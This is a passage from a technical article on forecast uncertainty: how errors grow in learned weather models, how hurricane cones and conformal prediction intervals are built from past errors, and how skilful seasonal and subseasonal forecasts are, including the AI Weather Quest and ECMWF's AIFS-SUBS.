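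The fast variables set the true system's Lyapunov exponent, as in the coupled Lorenz systems of Boffetta and colleagues. The coarsely trained network's exponent was about an eighth as large. The network was still chaotic, but its errors grew like those of Lorenz's three-variable system, which has no small scales.

This experiment is convincing because the researchers know the fast growth is there. It also counts against blaming training on squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts, because the same training produced fast growth when the data were complete. The fault can't come only from merging observations into weather analyses, because it also appeared in networks trained on Lorenz-96 and on a simulated climate, neither of which involves observations.

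Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another sign of missing detail by training networks to run the weather backwards. Running the physical equations backwards fails immediately, because reversing friction makes small ripples grow explosively. A network trained on ERA5 still made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

For weather, they used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful (anomaly correlation above 0.6) for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, first at small scales and then at larger ones, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

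The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the Lorenz-96 one. A forecast in 1-hour steps applies the network 24 times as often as one in 24-hour steps, and each application adds error, so the lost skill may have little to do with realistic error growth. Selz and Craig note that the developers intended the shorter steps only to fill gaps between the longer ones, because accuracy fell as the step got shorter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have restored the real butterfly effect, and they also found that the 1-hour version created too much variation at the smallest scales and that its errors did not necessarily grow fastest where rain was falling.

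### Ensembles with their own noise

These tests mostly used networks that produce a single forecast from each starting state. GenCast was an exception, but Selz and Craig gave every ensemble member the same random noise, because different noise would have hidden the tiny changes they wanted to follow. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between members. They compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast, AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and a probabilistic version of NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with all forecasts again starting on 26 June 2021.

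At wavelengths of 4,000 and 40,000 km, the spread of all four learned ensembles grew realistically. Three began with less spread than ECMWF's ensemble but caught up within about 12 hours. At 400 km, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 was saturated from the start. NeuralGCM's spread started more than ten times lower and should have grown quickly, but didn't.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned ensembles struggle to reproduce fast early error growth at small scales. At 400 km, though, only NeuralGCM clearly failed, because the spread of the other three ensembles had no room left to grow. Ensembles with ordinary noise are therefore a poor test of how tiny errors grow.

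The small-scale spread can still have the wrong form. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about a separate study of GenCast, compares the model's fine detail to static on an old television and says it lacks the sharp filaments needed to represent the core of the jet stream. Even so, the post calls GenCast's performance on conventional scores a genuine advance.

### Why the spread can be right when the response is wrong

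A learned model's forecast errors can grow at a realistic rate while the difference between two of its runs grows too slowly. Forecast error is measured against the real atmosphere, so it includes the effects of thunderstorms that the model doesn't simulate. The difference between two runs lacks those effects because neither run contains thunderstorms.

The missing part of the error growth is small at today's level of starting error. Selz, Riemer and Craig estimated in 2022 that fast small-scale growth takes over only when starting errors fall below about a tenth of their present size. We can see the consequence by reusing Dalcher and Kalnay's growth law, which adds a constant source of error, S, to logistic growth. Here S represents the effect of real thunderstorms on the large-scale weather instead of the model's faults.

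This example uses the earlier growth rate of 0.35 per day and assumes that today's starting error is 5% of saturation. If S equals ordinary growth at a tenth of today's starting error, it is 0.175% of saturation per day. The table gives the time until a single run is no better than the climatological mean.

| Starting error, compared with today's | With the small-scale source | Without it |
|---|---|---|
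| The same | 10.6 days | 10.9 days |
| A tenth | 15.6 days | 17.6 days |
| A hundredth | 17.3 days | 24.2 days |
| A thousandth | 17.6 days | 30.8 days |

With today's errors, leaving out the source changes the answer by about seven hours, which a forecaster comparing spread with error would hardly notice. With errors a thousand times smaller, leaving it out adds 13 days and removes the limit, since each further tenfold cut in error adds another 6.6 days. A constant source only crudely represents the growth of errors from small scales to larger ones, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between the rows.

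A learned model that lacks the source of fast error growth therefore can't show that the atmosphere has no two-week limit. This applies to GraphCast's month-long fits to known weather, which depend on how the network responds to very small changes in the initial conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues fairly point out that disagreeing with a physics-based model doesn't prove a network wrong, since physics-based models have faults too and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere to check. But in their Lorenz-96 experiment, the true system had fast error growth and the coarsely trained network still did not reproduce it. We would expect slow error growth in a network trained on ERA5 whether or not the atmosphere has a two-week limit.

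Running FGN with its noise switched back on doesn't give the predictability limit either. FGN starts all its members from the same two weather states, so their spread after six hours comes entirely from the noise and from differences between its four networks. Training sets the size of that spread to match past forecast errors, which include the errors in past analyses. If forecasters gave FGN perfect starting states, its members would still separate about as fast as they do now.

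If new satellites made the analyses much more accurate, FGN's forecasts would improve but its intervals would stay nearly as wide, so they would cover too many outcomes until its developers retrained it. If an important satellite failed, the intervals would be too narrow. A physics-based ensemble can respond sooner, because the forecasting centre that runs it can change the size of the starting perturbations when the analyses get better or worse.

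## 1999 to 2026: intervals built from past errors

Forecasters can also set an interval without modelling how errors grow. They collect the errors of past forecasts at each lead time, then make the new interval wide enough to cover the desired share of those errors. If the errors grow quickly and then saturate, the intervals widen quickly and then level off. Meteorologists have drawn hurricane forecasts this way for more than twenty years. Conformal prediction is a general version of this method, and Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published early forms of it in 1999.

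### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of a storm's centre at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. It draws a circle around each position and shades the area the circles sweep out along the track to form a cone. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026), each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The table gives the radii in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km). The 2008 figures come from the center's 2008 document of the same title.

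| Hours ahead | Atlantic, 2008 | Atlantic, 2026 | Eastern and central North Pacific, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 | 67 | 39 | 37 |
| 36 | 92 | 49 | 48 |
| 48 | 118 | 62 | 56 |
| 60 | – | 77 | 66 |
| 72 | 170 | 95 | 78 |
| 96 | 233 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 305 | 200 | 138 |

The 2026 Atlantic radius grows eightfold, from 46 km at 12 hours to 370 km at five days. The square-root rule, fitted to the 12-hour circle, would give only 146 km at five days. The radius still doubles between day three and day five, so these errors are far from saturation.

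The Center revises the radii every year, and they have shrunk so much that the two-day circle of 2026 is smaller than the one-day circle of 2008. The National Hurricane Center (2026) reports that most of the Atlantic circles shrank by 4 to 8% between 2025 and 2026. When the cone first appeared in 2002, the radii were the average errors of the previous ten years. The present definition dates from 2007.

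A five-year sample overstates current errors when forecasts are improving. Since 2008 the three-day radius has fallen by about 3% a year, and the errors used for the 2026 cone are on average three years old. If the improvement continues at that rate, the three-day circle is about 10% too large. For Gaussian errors with equal spread in all directions, it would contain nearly three-quarters of the positions instead of two-thirds.

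The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately. In 2008 the Center estimated that a storm's whole five-day track would stay inside the cone roughly 60 to 70% of the time. If misses at the seven lead times then in use had been independent, only 6% of storms would have stayed inside every circle, but misses clustered in the same storms. The cone also does not reflect most timing errors, because a storm that follows the forecast path too slowly stays inside the cone even when it is far outside the circle for that hour.

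During the 2026 season the Center is also issuing an experimental cone. The National Hurricane Center (2026) describes it as a chain of ellipses, with axes based on the 90th percentiles of how far storms are ahead of or behind the forecast and how far they are to the left or right. The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm 90% of the time. That looks too high if the axes equal the two percentiles. Each ellipse would then fit inside a strip that contains the 90% of storms least far ahead or behind, but would miss those in the strip that are too far to the left or right, so it would contain less than 90% of storms. With independent Gaussian errors, the ellipse would contain about 74%, and its axes would have to be 30% longer to reach 90%.

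### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the same idea into a procedure with a proven coverage rate. *conformalForecast*, which describes an R package for such intervals, credits the split version to Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. For a chosen lead time and a miss rate α (0.1 for a 90% interval), it works as follows:

1. Divide the past cases into two parts, and fit the forecasting method to the first part only.
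2. Forecast each of the n cases in the second part, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, forecast ŷ and state the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 calibration errors, q is the 90th smallest. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has exactly a 90% chance of being no larger than q. The rank histogram applies the same reasoning to ensemble members. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no errors tie, exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

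The guarantee doesn't depend on the forecasting method. A bad method has large past errors, so its intervals are wide, but they still have the right coverage.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the forecaster might have collected. If the forecaster keeps using one set of 99 errors, the true coverage is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%. With fewer than nine past errors, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the only interval with guaranteed 90% coverage is infinitely wide.

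### Why the order of the errors matters

The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities are the same in any order. This holds for independent errors from a fixed distribution but usually not for errors in a time series, because each tends to resemble the ones just before it.

Suppose forecast errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in settled seasons and 2 in stormy ones. The two kinds of season are equally common and occur at random. A forecaster uses many errors from one season to set a 90% interval for the next. Coverage is 90% if both seasons are of the same kind, 59% if a stormy season follows a settled one, and 99.9% if a settled season follows a stormy one. Average coverage is about 85%. All the errors have the same marginal distribution, but a whole season of them provides only one independent observation of the kind of season.

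Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka measured a similar effect in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026). They simulated a noisy rotating system and aimed for 97.5% coverage one step ahead. Coverage was 97.5% and hardly varied between repetitions when they drew calibration states independently from the system's long-run distribution. Average coverage fell to 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, when they used consecutive states from a single run, and to 81.5% when the run had not yet settled into its usual behaviour.

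A long record helps if the dependence fades with time, a property called mixing. In the example of seasons, a forecaster who calibrates on errors from many seasons gets 90% coverage over the long run. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026), Popa, Basu and Wells put a number on the remaining loss. If N forecasts are far enough apart to leave a gap of at least h between the data involved in one and the data involved in the next, coverage is at least

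1 − α − (N − 1)β(h)

Here β(h) measures how strongly the system still depends on its past after a gap of h, and zero means complete independence. Suppose β(h) = e^(−h/5), with h in days. Losing at most one percentage point with 100 forecasts then requires gaps of 46 days. Ten-day forecasts would have to start 56 days apart, and collecting 100 of them would take about 15 years. Popa and colleagues stress that the result doesn't cover the usual case, in which forecasters issue overlapping forecasts every day.

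Chaos can help here, because the process that eventually makes a forecast useless also gives the forecaster new cases to learn from. In the doubling map, an instrument accurate to about one millionth shows the first 20 binary digits of the state, so a forecast from one reading is useless after 20 steps. Readings 20 or more steps apart share no digits, and in the long run the digits behave like independent coin tosses, so such readings are completely independent.

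### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

No amount of mixing helps if the errors change permanently, for example because forecasters install a new model. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the intervals after every outcome. The forecaster still takes quantiles of past errors, but uses a working miss rate αₜ in place of the target α:

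αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.005. These adjustments cancel when one outcome in ten is a miss.

Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

(average miss rate) − α = (α₁ − α_(T+1))/(γT)

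The working rate can't move far outside the range from zero to one, because at zero or below the interval becomes infinitely wide and never misses, and at one or above it becomes empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With the values above, the miss rate over ten years of daily forecasts is within about half a percentage point of the target. This result requires no assumptions about the system, so it holds for chaotic and drifting sequences of outcomes, and even for sequences chosen to make the method fail.

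Such a general guarantee ensures little about any one forecast, because a forecaster can also achieve 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

Popa and colleagues forecast a simulated system one step ahead and, partway through the test, suddenly raised the standard deviation of the observation noise from 0.15 to 0.35. Fixed-width split conformal intervals covered 95% of outcomes before the change, as intended, but only 60% after it. Adaptive intervals covered 83% over the first 50 steps after the change and 94% over the whole noisy period. An ordinary Gaussian interval with a standard deviation calculated from the latest 100 errors did almost as well (93%), so most of the benefit came from using recent errors rather than from the conformal method.

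### Feedback that arrives late

In that test, each forecast's outcome was known one step later. A forecaster who issues a 30-day forecast must wait 30 days for the outcome, and will have issued 29 more forecasts in the meantime. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse this case for a delay of τ steps. Their update is

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

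With a delay of five steps, the working rate for step 6 depends only on the result at step 1, the rate for step 7 only on the result at step 2, and so on. The method is therefore equivalent to five ordinary adaptive sequences, each using every fifth result. Daily 30-day forecasts give 30 sequences, each with about 12 updates a year. If we apply the ordinary bound to each, the maximum gap between average and target coverage after ten years grows from the half a percentage point above to almost 16 points. Average coverage is then guaranteed only to be above about 74%, though actual coverage may be much closer to 90%.

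Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, also proves a coverage guarantee at each lead time, but the R package *conformalForecast* lists no established long-run guarantee for its own multistep version. The two recent sources don't contradict each other, because their methods adjust different rates. When an outcome arrives, El Halabi and Brandt adjust the rate that produced the interval for that outcome, while the package adjusts its latest rate, which that interval never used. The package also includes conformal PID control, which adjusts the interval width directly and takes account of accumulated past misses. Under some conditions, its miss rate at each lead time converges to the target, but more slowly at longer lead times.

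The harm from the delay depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which dependence in the errors fades. In their simplest simulations, where each error was a fraction of the last plus noise, this ratio largely determined how well the intervals performed. It explained less when the persistence was in the size of the errors or in hidden regimes. For a 30-day weather forecast the ratio is usually large. By the time a forecaster learns that last month's interval was too narrow, the weather pattern responsible has gone, and widening today's interval may be a mistake.

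### Several lead times at once

Errors grow with lead time, so the forecaster needs a separate q for each lead time. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026), which applies conformal methods to equations for quantities that vary in space and time, reports results for a constant-width band with a 90% coverage target. The band's coverage was 91% at the first step in three settings. By step 20, it was 90% in one setting, 98% in another and 68% in the third.

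Intervals have to be wider if the whole path must stay inside them. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted miss rate equally among the lead times. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) cites an earlier method that used it with neural networks, assuming that whole time series are exchangeable. For ten lead times, the band is almost the same as the earlier one for independent errors. For 30, each interval can miss only one time in 300, so a Gaussian interval has to be 78% wider than an ordinary 90% one. An interval built from past errors needs at least 299 of them, and collecting that many 30-day forecasts without overlap would take almost 25 years.

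Another approach takes the largest error on each past path and uses a quantile of those errors to set the width of the whole band. This needs only one quantile, but the largest errors usually come at the end of the path, so the band is far too wide at the start. Dividing each error by the typical error at its lead time before taking the largest would avoid most of that excess width. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) constructs regions intended to contain the whole path while allowing for differences in uncertainty between lead times and for dependence among the outcomes.

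### Tests on chaotic and other simulated systems

*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (Fasel, 2025) combined conformal intervals with equations learned from data. The method for learning them starts with a library of possible terms, such as X, XY and Z², and keeps the few that best explain how the system changes. Fasel fitted many sets of equations to resampled data, averaged their forecasts and set the interval from recent errors. He tested this on Lorenz's 1963 system, a version of the Rössler system with at least two positive Lyapunov exponents, and a chaotic system from nuclear physics. In all three, the intervals reached their target coverage, though they were wider than in his main example, a simple model of predators and prey.

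That result is useful because the learned equations were imperfect and the systems were chaotic. But Fasel averaged coverage over time. In Lorenz's system, small errors grow at very different rates around the attractor, and an average can't show whether the intervals were wider where errors grew faster.

Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues tried to avoid collecting errors at every lead time. Their method needs only q, the quantile of the one-step errors, and a number L, the most by which one step of the forecasting model can stretch the distance between two states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds a new one-step error, so if none of those exceeds q, the error after k steps is at most

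q(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The forecaster uses this as the radius at step k. Each one-step error exceeds q with probability at most α, so the whole path through step k stays inside with probability at least 1 − kα.

They compared this bound with other methods over five steps, with α = 0.025:

| How the radius is set | Coverage at step 5 | Coverage of whole path | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
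| One-step radius at every step | 54.5% | 35.2% | 0.13 |
| Error-propagation bound | 89.4% | 89.1% | 0.39 |
| Separate quantile for each step | 97.5% | 88.7% | 2.33 |
| Quantile of largest error on the path | 99.4% | 97.5% | 3.01 |

The bound seems to give the same whole-path coverage as separate quantiles while using a radius one-sixth as large. Much of this reduction comes from the test system, which receives a large jolt on 2.2% of steps and only faint noise on the rest. A one-step radius with 97.5% coverage can therefore leave out all the jolts. About 11% of five-step paths include a jolt, which matches the share that the bound misses. Separate quantiles also aim for 97.5% coverage at the fifth step, so they have to be large enough to include most jolts.

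The test system isn't chaotic, and the bound would be much less useful in one that was. For the doubling map L is 2, so the radius roughly doubles at each step without limit, as in the first example. For the logistic map, errors double on average, but L is 4, the steepest slope on the curve. After ten steps the bound is about 340 times as wide as it would be if every step doubled the error. The guaranteed coverage also falls with lead time, reaching zero after 40 steps when α = 0.025.

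Popa and colleagues compared six kinds of interval around forecasts from a form of reservoir computing, the technique that Pathak's group had used on flickering flame fronts. Their real data were records of ozone in Los Angeles, solar power, air pollution in Beijing and exchange rates, which are not standard examples of chaos. For forecasts one step ahead with a 95% target, adaptive intervals covered 94.3% to 95.4% of outcomes in all four records. A method that gives recent errors more weight covered 95.4% for ozone but only 85.7% for solar power. They also tried targets from 80% to 97.5%, and no method was calibrated for every record at every target.

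### Right on average, wrong in each state

If the forecaster in the example of settled and stormy seasons calibrates on enough of both, overall coverage is exactly 90%, and the interval extends 2.6 units to either side of the forecast in every season. This is 59% too wide in settled seasons, where it covers 99% of outcomes, and 21% too narrow in stormy seasons, where it covers 81%. The interval score is 14% worse than if each season had its own correct width. The contrast can be far greater in a chaotic system, because differences in error growth multiply from step to step. The hurricane cone has the same weakness, since every storm in an ocean basin gets the same circles that season, however uncertain its track.

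More data can't remove this problem completely. *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every state from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. In a chaotic system, the forecaster has past errors only from states similar to today's, not from exactly the same state. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage in every state, whatever the error distribution there, would have to allow for errors of any size.

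Forecasters can still improve on using one interval width for every forecast. They can calibrate separately for groups of similar states, although each group then has fewer past errors, or they can give more weight to past errors from situations like today's. One of the methods that Popa and colleagues tested uses this weighting. For solar power, its intervals were about half as wide as the others and covered 96% of outcomes. Solar output is easy to predict at night, so a single width is much too wide then. For ozone and exchange rates, the same method's coverage fell to about 93%, below the 95% target.

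A third method scales past errors by the ensemble's spread. The forecaster divides each past error by the spread on that day, finds the quantile of these ratios and multiplies it by today's spread. For example, if the spread is 0.5 in settled seasons and 1 in stormy ones, half of what it should be in both, the 90% quantile of the ratios is 3.29. The intervals then extend 1.64 units to either side in settled seasons and 3.29 in stormy ones, which gives 90% coverage in both. If the spread is unrelated to the day's error, average coverage is still right for exchangeable cases, but the varying widths make the score worse.

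All these refinements need past cases, which become scarce as lead times lengthen. A forecaster who predicts the coming winter once a year needs nine years of errors for the simplest finite 90% interval, and many more to learn whether the interval's width should vary from winter to winter.

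## 2014 to 2026: forecasts weeks to years ahead, and how they have scored

In November nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on 20 January, but some forecasters can say, with modest skill, whether the winter is likely to be milder than usual. By January the atmosphere has lost nearly all trace of its November state, so this skill must come from something that changes more slowly. In 1975 Lorenz called prediction from the starting state "predictability of the first kind". His "predictability of the second kind" concerns how weather statistics respond to outside conditions such as sea temperature. Because of this second kind, a long-range forecast interval can settle on a version of climatology that is shifted towards warm or cold, wet or dry, and is sometimes a little narrower.

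### Why a season is easier than a day

El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that usually lasts most of a year, moves the main areas of tropical rain, which bends jet streams thousands of kilometres away. Wet or dry soil can affect temperatures for weeks. Two slow events in the atmosphere also help forecasts. The Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO) is a region of cloud and rain that travels eastward through the tropics over one to two months. In a sudden stratospheric warming, the winds that circle the North Pole in winter, about 30 km up, weaken and reverse, and this affects the weather below for weeks. In simulations by Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026), northern Europe then tends to be colder and drier than usual, and southern Europe warmer and wetter.

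These shifts are small compared with day-to-day weather, but they last longer, so averaging over time removes less of the shift than of the weather. Suppose weather alone gives daily temperatures a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and each spell of weather lasts about five days and is independent of the next. The sea also shifts temperatures for the whole season. This shift has a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees, and the forecaster knows it exactly.

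| Forecast for | Share of variance due to the shift | 90% interval, compared with climatology |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4% | 2% narrower |
| One week's average | 5% | 3% narrower |
| A 90-day average | 42% | 24% narrower |

Averaging over a week helps little, because a week contains little more than one independent spell of weather. This is partly why meteorologists call the range from two to six weeks ahead the "predictability desert". Schloer and colleagues explain that the starting state no longer helps much at that range, and the slow influences are still weak. Forecasts there have useful skill only occasionally, for example when the MJO is strong.

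### Grading seasonal forecasts

In 2014 Antje Weisheimer and Tim Palmer graded ECMWF's seasonal forecasts from 1 to 5 in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*. They argued that calibration should come first, since people can't base decisions on probabilities that don't match how often events happen. For each region, they took events such as a winter in the coldest third of the record and plotted the observed frequency of each against its forecast probability.

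When observed frequency is plotted against forecast probability, calibrated forecasts give a line with a slope of one. If an event has a long-run frequency of 33% but happens 40% of the time when the forecast probability is 60%, the slope is about a quarter, and the forecasts contain some information but greatly overstate it. Weisheimer and Palmer gave the top grade where the slope was consistent with one, and the bottom grade where it was negative, meaning that the event happened less often when its forecast probability was higher. The grades varied widely between regions and between temperature and rainfall. Forecasts of summer rainfall in northern Europe did exceptionally badly.

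A user can correct a shallow slope by pulling the probabilities towards climatology, but only if the slope is known. It is usually poorly known because three decades of past forecasts contain only about thirty winters. Pooling neighbouring places adds little independent data, since they share the same winters.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

Some seasonal forecasts appear to have the opposite fault, underconfidence. The North Atlantic Oscillation is a variation in the air pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores, and it largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild, wet winter or a cold, dry one. In 2014 Adam Scaife and colleagues at the UK Met Office reported that the average of 24 model runs, started around the beginning of November, correlated at 0.62 with the oscillation's actual state over 20 winters. Yet the individual runs differed so much that their average predicted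 the real oscillation far better than it predicted any single run.

In *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (2018), Scaife and Doug Smith reviewed this and similar cases. The usual measure is the ratio of predictable components:

RPC = r/√(σ²_signal/σ²_total)

Here r is the correlation between the ensemble mean and the outcomes, σ²_signal is the year-to-year variance of the ensemble mean, and σ²_total is the variance of the individual members. For a large ensemble, the denominator is the correlation between the ensemble mean and one of its members. In a perfect ensemble the outcome behaves like one more member, so the ratio is one. A ratio above one means the real world is more predictable than the model.

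Suppose r is 0.6 and the signal accounts for 9% of the members' variance, so the denominator is 0.3 and the ratio is 2. If members and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's spread is 0.95, but correcting the signal could reduce it to 0.80. The raw 90% intervals are therefore 19% too wide. They are also centred too close to normal, which partly offsets the extra width, so they cover 93% of outcomes. Doubling the ensemble mean's departure from normal and then narrowing the spread would correct both errors. Dirkson and Buehner's exaggerated ensemble needed the reverse, with its departures halved.

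A weak signal also makes the ensemble mean noisier. In this example the forecaster needs nearly six times as many runs as with a perfect model to average out the noise equally well. The shortfall in the signal seems to be larger for forecasts years ahead. In 2020 Smith and colleagues reported, from predictions covering six decades, that models underestimate the predictable part of decade-to-decade changes in the North Atlantic Oscillation by a factor of about ten. They concluded that forecasters need about a hundred times as many runs as with perfect models.

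Researchers haven't agreed on the cause. One explanation is that passing storms strengthen shifts in the jet stream more in the real atmosphere than in models, especially coarse ones. Models may also respond too weakly to the ocean or the stratosphere. Kristian Strommen and Tim Palmer suggested in 2019 that the real atmosphere stays in preferred patterns longer than the simulated one does, which would give the real atmosphere a stronger signal.

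Chance may account for part of the paradox. With 20 independent winters, the 95% range around a correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.24 to 0.83. Weisheimer and colleagues found in 2019 that the paradox was present in recent decades but not in the middle of the twentieth century. They also found that the spread of ECMWF's ensemble matched its error well. This match is weaker evidence against the paradox than it seems, because the spread in the example above exceeds the error by only 12%, which is less than the uncertainty of about 13% in an error estimated from 30 winters.

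Wrongly correcting the ensemble distorts coverage more than wrongly leaving it alone. If the ratio really is 2 and a forecaster leaves the ensemble alone, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes cover 93%. Coverage falls to 81% if the forecaster doubles the signal and narrows the spread when the ratio is really 1. Because the records are so short, correcting only part of the apparent gap seems wiser.

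### Five categories, three and four weeks ahead

Seasonal forecasters mostly test their methods on past years, whose outcomes they or their models may already have learned from. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest avoids this problem by collecting forecasts in real time. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's first six months. Each week, teams forecast average temperature, average air pressure and total rainfall for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For every place on a global grid (only land for temperature and rainfall), they give the probability of each of five categories that were equally common over the previous 20 years. ECMWF uses the ranked probability score to measure each team's skill relative to climatology, which gives every category 20%.

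The scores are small. From December 2025 to February 2026, only 7 of the 18 teams eligible for the overall ranking beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The table compares ECMWF's physics-based forecasts with those of the LP team, which came second for week three and third for week four.

| Forecast | LP, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LP, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
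| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

LP's method blends probabilities from ECMWF's raw forecasts with probabilities from a corrected version, without training a neural network. For temperature and pressure, the correction subtracts the average error of the last few weeks.

Suppose a reliable forecaster gives the five categories probabilities of 11%, 15.5%, 20%, 24.5% and 29% half the time, and the same numbers in reverse order the other half. The skill score is then about 0.066. For a Gaussian quantity, that score corresponds to 90% intervals about 6% narrower than climatology's. A score of 0.2 corresponds to intervals about 18% narrower.

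Some of the temperature skill may come from climate warming rather than from predicting the weather. The categories are based on the past 20 years, and the climate has warmed since the middle of that period. Where that warming equals a third of the usual variation in weekly temperature, as it might in parts of the tropics, a forecast based only on the warming would score about 0.06.

### Correcting the probabilities

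MicroDuet, from a team at Microsoft and several universities, won the first two seasons. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, probabilistic bias correction. The method corrects another model's probabilities in two ways, without simulating the weather itself.

The first correction removes the model's recurring errors for the place and time of year. If a model's forecasts for past Januaries gave the coldest fifth of temperatures an average probability of 35%, but temperatures fell there only 20% of the time, the method subtracts 15 percentage points. It uses data from up to 20 past years and includes however many weeks around the date worked best in the latest three years. The second correction is a regression at each grid point that combines the model's probability with the climatological frequency and the observed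 weather of two recent weeks. The final forecast is the average of the two corrected forecasts.

Guan and colleagues tested this on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2016 to 2024. The raw temperature and pressure forecasts scored below zero, meaning their miscalibration outweighed their information. ECMWF's routine correction, which compares each forecast with the model's own past forecasts for the same time of year, raised temperature skill to between 0.07 and 0.10. The new method raised it by a further 26 to 37%. For rainfall, the new method tripled the raw forecasts' skill of 0.023, while the routine correction reduced it to almost zero.

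MicroDuet combines these corrected forecasts with a corrected version of PoET, a neural network that adjusts ECMWF's ensemble. From September to November 2025 it placed first for all three variables at both lead times, ahead of 34 teams. Its rainfall scores were only 0.06 to 0.07, but all six weather centres in the comparison scored below zero for rainfall. It also ranked first overall at both lead times the following winter. Talib and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model for every variable and lead time, whereas the best purely learned model clearly did so only for rainfall.

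The significance tests used only 26 weekly forecasts, and successive weeks share the same El Niño conditions and often the same stratospheric winds. The ranking has also changed since, and ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026.

More models beat climatology as the year went on. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) shows that much of the increase came from new entrants, while the number of skilful models among regular participants stayed fairly stable. Talib and colleagues had earlier taken the first part of the rise as a sign that teams were improving their systems. The summary also shows that skill was particularly high during the current El Niño–related event and recent heatwaves, as one would expect if skill is concentrated in certain periods. In its newsletter, ECMWF (2026) stresses the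 value of correcting physics-based forecasts and of combining different models. For the competition's second year, it is adding forecasts of the MJO and of the number of tropical storm days.

### ECMWF's own learned model

On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced that it had begun running AIFS-SUBS, its first learned model for this range, experimentally in real time. The model is a version of the AIFS-ENS ensemble that advances a day at a time instead of six hours, so less error builds up by week six. Its developers added more levels in the stratosphere and a variable for the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which reveals the tropical clouds of the MJO.

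Schloer and colleagues tested AIFS-SUBS on the years 2007 to 2011, which they had kept out of the training data. They needed several years because the events that provide skill happen only a few times a year. Overall, AIFS-SUBS matched the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in weeks two to six and had smaller average biases. Its forecasts of the MJO's cloud pattern stayed useful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based ensemble. In forecasts of the January 2009 stratospheric warming that started on 13 January, half of the AIFS-SUBS members predicted the reversal of the polar winds, while none of the physics-based members did.

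Schloer and colleagues warn that five years contain few independent MJO events, and the test period included only four stratospheric warmings. In the Weather Quest, a version of AIFS-SUBS scored only slightly higher overall than the physics-based model over 29 weeks, and lower for temperature. AIFS-SUBS forecasts only the atmosphere, although much of the predictability at this range comes from the ocean and land. Its practical advantage is that each run uses about 200 times less energy, partly because the grid is coarser, so ECMWF could run ensembles of around 1,000 members.

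ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announcement includes a forecast for Christmas week, made on 29 November, that leans towards temperatures about one degree above normal over most of Europe. ECMWF says such maps show a shift in likelihood relative to climatology "rather than a precise forecast".

### Has anyone broken Lorenz's limit?

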